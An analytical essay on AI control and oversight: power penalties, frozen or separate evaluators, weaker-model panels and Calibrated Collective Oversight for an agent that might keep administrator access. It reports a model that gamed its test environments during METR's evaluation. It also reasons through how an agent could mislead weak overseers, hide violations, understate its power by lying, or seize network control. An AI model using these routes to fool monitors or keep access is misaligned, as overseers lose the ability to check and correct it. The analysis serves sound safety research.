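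Experiments with language models gave similar results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimization but didn't end it, because all the members shared some mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of different models judged a policy's answers to school maths problems. The group's scores were smoother than a single judge's, but in both cases the scores kept rising after longer training while the share of correct answers fell. These experiments didn't necessarily add a margin for disagreement when they combined the scores, but a margin couldn't have helped where the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

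### The cost of caution

Extra caution also blocks harmless work. Even if the maintenance agent correctly values the quick, harmless repair method, the margin reduces the method's score from 1.15 to 1.15 − 0.2σ, so the agent chooses the slow method whenever σ is above 1. Like other false alarms, this one lasts, because σ never falls while the agent avoids the quick method.

A designer may respond by lowering *k*. If σ for the quick method is 1.5, the agent starts using it once *k* is below about 1.33. But with that smaller margin, the chance that at least one of the fifty versions of keeping access gets past the penalty rises from 1.2% to about 11%.

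Researchers have found similar drawbacks. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents learned their tasks more slowly under stricter safety thresholds. One of Yu and colleagues' datasets came partly from a fully trained hopping robot. On that data, copying the recorded behaviour scored 112, where 100 is expert level, while the cautious method scored 24 and the same method without the penalty scored 56. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that the cautious method often fails to recover expert performance even when the data contain it. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which always assuming the worst outcome did more harm than good.

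In Zhu and colleagues' tool-call tests, a rule they label pessimistic succeeded 41.6% of the time on the benchmark where accepting every revision did so much damage. The language model succeeded 69.1% of the time without the world model, and their own check, which fits the margin to each comparison, beat both. How well a margin works therefore depends on whether it matches the error in the particular decision. Choosing *k* well requires cases where the designer knows the right answer, and conformal calibration uses such cases to set it.

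Cohen and Hutter's agent has the same problem in principle, since their theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. The first repair of a new kind of server is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves it to the mentor. The mentor is also their solution, because a person who carries out an unfamiliar but harmless action supplies data the agent would never collect itself. If the standard deviation of 1.5 for the quick repair reflects a single observation, two independent demonstrations by an engineer would lower it to 0.87. The method would then score 0.98, and the agent would start using it with the margin unchanged.

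## Measuring power with a frozen or separate evaluator

A designer can go further than providing a mentor and have an evaluator outside the agent's control estimate power. The evaluator supplies the values of acting and of doing nothing, and the penalty formula stays the same. If the company guards the evaluator properly, the agent can't edit the evaluator's weights or records. But the agent still chooses what the evaluator has to evaluate, and it may have information that the evaluator doesn't.

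Designers have four main options:

| Evaluator | What the agent can still influence | What the evaluator can't know | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the agent's estimator | The situations it has to judge | Anything the agent learned after the freeze | Falls behind as the agent learns |
| Separately trained model | The logs it trains on | Abilities that no log shows | Keeps up only through retraining, which lets in more of the agent's data |
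| Panel of weaker models | The text and code the panel reads | Consequences too complicated for any member to follow | The gap grows whenever the agent improves and the panel doesn't |
| People | What they see and how much of it | What the agent knows but hasn't shown | They can revise their idea of power, but their time stays limited |

### A frozen copy

Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agent already had a frozen estimator, since its Q-network stayed fixed while the agent learned its task. Freezing stops the agent's behaviour from affecting the estimator's training, so false records have no effect. It also gives the agent's search a fixed target.

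Some of a frozen copy's estimates go out of date more than others. Suppose the copy values keeping administrator access at 16, but the agent has since learned to do more with that access, so its true value is now 20. The old estimate still gives a penalty of 0.60, which is enough to make the agent hand the access back.

The danger is that the frozen copy, like any fixed model, keeps the penalty low for options that looked harmless when it was frozen, even after the agent has learned to gain power from them.

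Engineers could replace the copy every month. It would then never be more than a month behind, but each new copy would have learned from a month of records that the agent influenced. To limit the effect of that influence, they could keep all the old copies and apply the highest penalty that any of them gives. A corrupted new copy then couldn't lower the penalty below the level set by the older ones. But the first copy's false alarms would become permanent, whatever later copies learned.

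Some evidence suggests that a frozen evaluator can cope with new situations. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that decides when a language-model agent should hand its task to a stronger model. On 300 unseen tasks, their frozen controller handed over 35% of the time and the success rate was 45%. A rule that handed over whenever the predicted risk of failure crossed a threshold did so 48% of the time, and the success rate was 37%. However, coping with new tasks is easier than coping with an agent that keeps learning.

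A high risk of failure isn't a good reason to hand over a task if the stronger model would fail too. In a set of simulated household tasks, Zhang and colleagues changed only what the controller learned to predict, from the chance of failure to the benefit of stepping in. Its regret, the amount lost compared with the best choice, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. This fits Zhu and colleagues' point about average accuracy, so a designer should test a power evaluator on the choices the agent will face.

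### A separately trained model

EELMA, the method that estimates empowerment from an agent's logs, is an evaluator of this kind. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights. Song and colleagues tested whether it would register a gain in access. They set up a shopping website where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administration panel. One agent, based on GPT-4o with a one-step memory, logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True empowerment can't be negative, so part of this is estimation error.)

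EELMA's score rose mainly when the agent entered the password. For the username alone, the difference between valid and invalid entries wasn't statistically significant. Nobody had marked logging in as important for EELMA, which is encouraging for a power penalty, although its records did include successful logins. But a penalty needs the estimate before the agent chooses an action, and here the estimate jumps when the agent is already gaining access.

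The agent can also distort the estimate unintentionally. In one group of web tasks, a Qwen2.5 model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. The variety of pages it reached raised its estimated empowerment, although it did poorly on the tasks. In a customer-service test, small models invented many different invalid tool calls, and the estimate counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

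Both errors overstate power, which is the safer direction for a single estimate, but a penalty depends on the difference between two estimates. If the agent's routine behaviour already produces a lot of meaningless variety, the estimate before a login is too high, and the gain from logging in looks smaller than it is. Song and colleagues also point out that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over the beliefs and decisions of others. AUP has the same gap.

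A designer could instead train a separate world model and calculate attainable utility from it. Heitzig and Potham's calculations of human power assume a decent world model like the "scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Such a system would have no incentive to distort the agent's score, but the people who build it might. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that choices about a world model's training, its level of detail and the set of possible goals could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and so to "wishful thinking". For example, a company that wants to deploy its maintenance agent has a reason to accept a world model in which the agent appears to have little power.

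### Weaker models and people as judges

*Confirmation bias* (2025) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the study of how a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. A weak evaluator has the advantage of being hard to corrupt. A short program that counts the agent's open sessions has no goals, engineers can test it thoroughly, and no argument from the agent can change its answer. But it will report one session whether that session gives access to one network or two. A stronger evaluator might notice the second network. To do so, it has to read the agent's code and explanations and reason about its plans, which gives the agent more ways to influence it.

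Making an evaluator weak protects it only against corruption. The agent can fool a weak evaluator more easily, by finding cases that it misjudges. The agent can mislead a small language model with text, and because the model understands less than the agent does, it can also miss some consequences even when the agent hides nothing.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested how large a capability gap can get before oversight fails, using four games between an overseer and a stronger system. At a fixed gap, the overseer usually failed in three of the four games, and its chances of success fell further as both became stronger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found weak language models could judge strong ones in some settings, but not once the gap became too large. A panel that works today may therefore stop working after the agent's next upgrade, even if the company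 upgrades the panel by the same amount.

When the maintenance agent discovers a second network, a human judge who learns of it can decide that "the network" now means both, which no frozen estimator can do. People also still seem to be better than models at questions without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, states that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations designed by models to be useful. Deciding whether an unfamiliar permission amounts to power over a company is probably closer to these tasks than to a maths problem.

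Human evaluators are limited by time. An agent that takes one step a minute takes 1,440 steps a day. A person who needs two minutes to judge a step and works on this for six hours can judge 180 of them, or one in eight. *The Oversight Game* treats the person as a player who decides when to check the agent, and proves that minimal checking can be compatible with safety under certain structural conditions. The maintenance agent can undermine such a scheme if its log makes an important step look routine. People may also see what they expect to see, which *Confirmation bias* presents as a challenge for scalable oversight. After months of harmless repairs, an engineer probably expects the next one to be harmless too.

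### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati turned the idea of a weaker panel into a working penalty, which they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. The scores that replace AUP's Q-values come from any number of overseers, which can be small language models, hand-written rules or Q-functions. The agent proposes several actions *a* in a situation *s* and gives each a utility *U*. Overseer *i* gives each a score $q_i$, and the penalty adds up how far these scores are from the scores of a cautious baseline action $a_0$:

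$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The system carries out the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. The formula doesn't need AUP's scale, because λ is no longer a constant that the designer has to guess. After each step, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in ten is harmful.

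The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After step *t*, the average loss so far equals

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

Now let $\bar\lambda$ be the level above which the agent always chooses the baseline. The method assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, so λ can't rise any further once it has passed $\bar\lambda$, and it can overshoot by at most one adjustment. The average loss is therefore at most

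$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

The second term shrinks to zero over time. Overman and Bayati prove the result without assuming anything about probabilities, and it holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chooses.

The level $\bar\lambda$ exists only if every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero. This condition fails if overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, and if the penalty is positive but tiny, the condition holds but gives little practical protection. Suppose waiting is the baseline and the overseers give keeping the access a penalty of 0.001. With the usual task reward of 1.4, the agent keeps the access until λ reaches 1,400. Since λ rises by 0.09 per violation, that takes about 15,600 violations. The honest repair has a penalty of 0.05, so it scores less than waiting once λ passes 20.

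Moderate errors in the scores do less harm. If σ is the sum of the overseers' largest errors, the penalty is off by at most 2σ. If the correct penalty for keeping the access is 0.60, then with perfect scores, any λ of at least 1.4 / 0.60, or about 2.3, prevents the agent from keeping it. With σ = 0.1, the λ needed to guarantee this rises to 1.4 / 0.40, or 3.5, and with σ = 0.25 it rises to 14. Once σ reaches 0.3, the measured penalty could be zero, so no λ is guaranteed to work.

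### What the tests measured

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can gain rewards by acting unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games. Five overseers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The games don't let players do nothing, so the baseline was the option with the fewest ethical violations. λ started at 0. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game.

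| | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The method came close to its targets in both games. With the 15% target, the agent lost no reward in the first game, but even that target reduced its reward by about a fifth in the second. In a separate coding test, panels of weaker models also kept a stronger agent's rate of deliberately flawed work close to the target, though the agent solved fewer problems than it did without the panels.

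A further experiment compared the method with ordinary AUP, using Q-values as the scores in both. An agent crossed a grid and did harm when it entered cells containing animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. Ordinary AUP used a fixed λ of 0.2. At similar rates of harm (22.5% for AUP and 22.9% for the new method), the new method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP. Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs, because its λ changed with the seasons.

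None of these tests measured power. The overseers in MACHIAVELLI judged ethics, and separate calls to Sonnet 4.5, which was also the model playing, labelled which options were violations. The table therefore shows how well the method controls the rate of violations as labelled by Sonnet.

The target rate is also poorly suited to limiting power. Suppose a single overseer scores the maintenance agent's options correctly, giving the usual penalties of 0.05 for an honest repair and 0.60 for keeping its access, and the company detects every case in which the agent keeps its access. λ starts at 1 and drops by 0.01 with each honest repair. After 28 repairs it is 0.72, low enough that the agent keeps its access. That raises λ to 0.81, and after nine more honest repairs the agent keeps its access again. From then on, it takes control of the network in one repair out of ten, which is the rate the designer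 specified.

If nobody notices that the agent has kept its access, the recorded loss is 0 and λ keeps falling until it reaches zero after 100 steps and the penalty disappears. Overman and Bayati prove that random mistakes in the recorded losses average out and that delays in recording losses matter less over time. But if the mistakes are systematic and every recorded loss can be too low by up to 0.2, the real rate of harm can stay 20 percentage points above the target forever. If the agent completely hides its violations, there is no guarantee about the real rate of harm.

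Overman and Bayati acknowledge that accurate losses are often unavailable, that some domains have no obvious safe baseline, and that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. One takeover in 1,000 steps gives a loss rate of 0.1%, which is within every target they tested.

### When the agent changes the measurement

Even an independent, competent and well-funded evaluator can get a number that depends on the measured system's behaviour, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The estimate uses about 230 tasks from some 80 families. Each model typically attempts every task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

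Sol often passed by exploiting flaws in the test environment or by using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The time horizon then depended on how the evaluators counted those attempts, as METR (2026) reported in June:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
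|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Leaving the attempts out gave such a wide interval because it removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model.

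It isn't obvious which row is right for a power estimate. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense when measuring how well Sol does legitimate software work. But power also includes what an agent could achieve by breaking the rules, so scoring every broken rule as a failure will leave out some real ability. However, a trick that works on one test's scoring may be useless elsewhere, and counting it as a success could overstate power just as badly.

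Sol didn't need to model how METR would use the number or have a goal about it. METR did observe substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment, and it believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also change how often a model cheats. So part of the variation may come from the evaluators' choices.

METR ultimately relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. An evaluator outside the agent may still depend on the company that built the agent. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

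Time horizons are uncertain even when no model cheats, because they also depend on how long people take to do the tasks. In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

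Errors shared by both values also matter less in a penalty. Cheating doesn't cancel this way because it is more common in some models and situations than in others.

Newer tests may make the problem harder. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The rest of the title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Scoring such tasks takes more judgement, so evaluators have fewer clear passes and fails to rely on.

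### Asking the agent's own model

If the agent knows more than any evaluator, the company could use the agent's knowledge without letting it calculate the penalty. In such a mixed design, the company sets the auxiliary goals, the baseline and the formula, and uses the agent's model only for factual questions, such as which servers a program with a given permission could change.

Overman and Bayati's MACHIAVELLI test had a partly mixed design, in which weak overseers supplied the penalty and separate calls to the agent's own model supplied the losses. A separate call doesn't choose the next move, so it gains nothing from a lenient answer. But if Sonnet doesn't recognise some kind of deception, it won't avoid that deception when playing or report it when judging.

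A simple way to combine the two sources is to have each estimate the change in attainable utility and base the penalty on the larger change. Suppose the agent's model knows about the second network but the company's evaluator doesn't, so the evaluator estimates a gain of 1 from keeping the access and the agent's model estimates 6. The penalty is 0.60, and the agent returns the access. If the agent's model gives a false estimate of 0.5, the evaluator's estimate of 1 applies instead, so the agent can lower the penalty to 0.10 but no further. This method also raises the penalties for harmless actions, because the larger of two noisy estimates is too high on average.

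Under this arrangement, the agent scores higher by lying. With a truthful answer, its best score is 0.95, for returning the access. With a false answer, it can keep the access and score 1.30. Outsiders could check a random share of the answers in a test copy of the network and fine the agent for false ones. The fine has to outweigh the gain of 0.35, so if they check one answer in ten, it has to be more than 3.5. But the test copy has to include the second network, which the company doesn't know about. And if Turner is right that training doesn't necessarily make reward the agent's goal, the fine has to come up often enough in training to affect the agent's behaviour.

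Fines may also teach the agent to give false answers that nobody can check. METR, which had access to Sol's raw chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it answers), considers it a good sign that OpenAI had refrained from training against this text, because such training would push the model to conceal its intentions. The company could treat the answers about power the same way, by never training the model on them or on the penalties based on them. The agent's planner would still take the penalty into account when choosing an action, but training would no longer reward the model for understating its power.

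A model might still understate its power for other reasons, and its answers alone wouldn't show this. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
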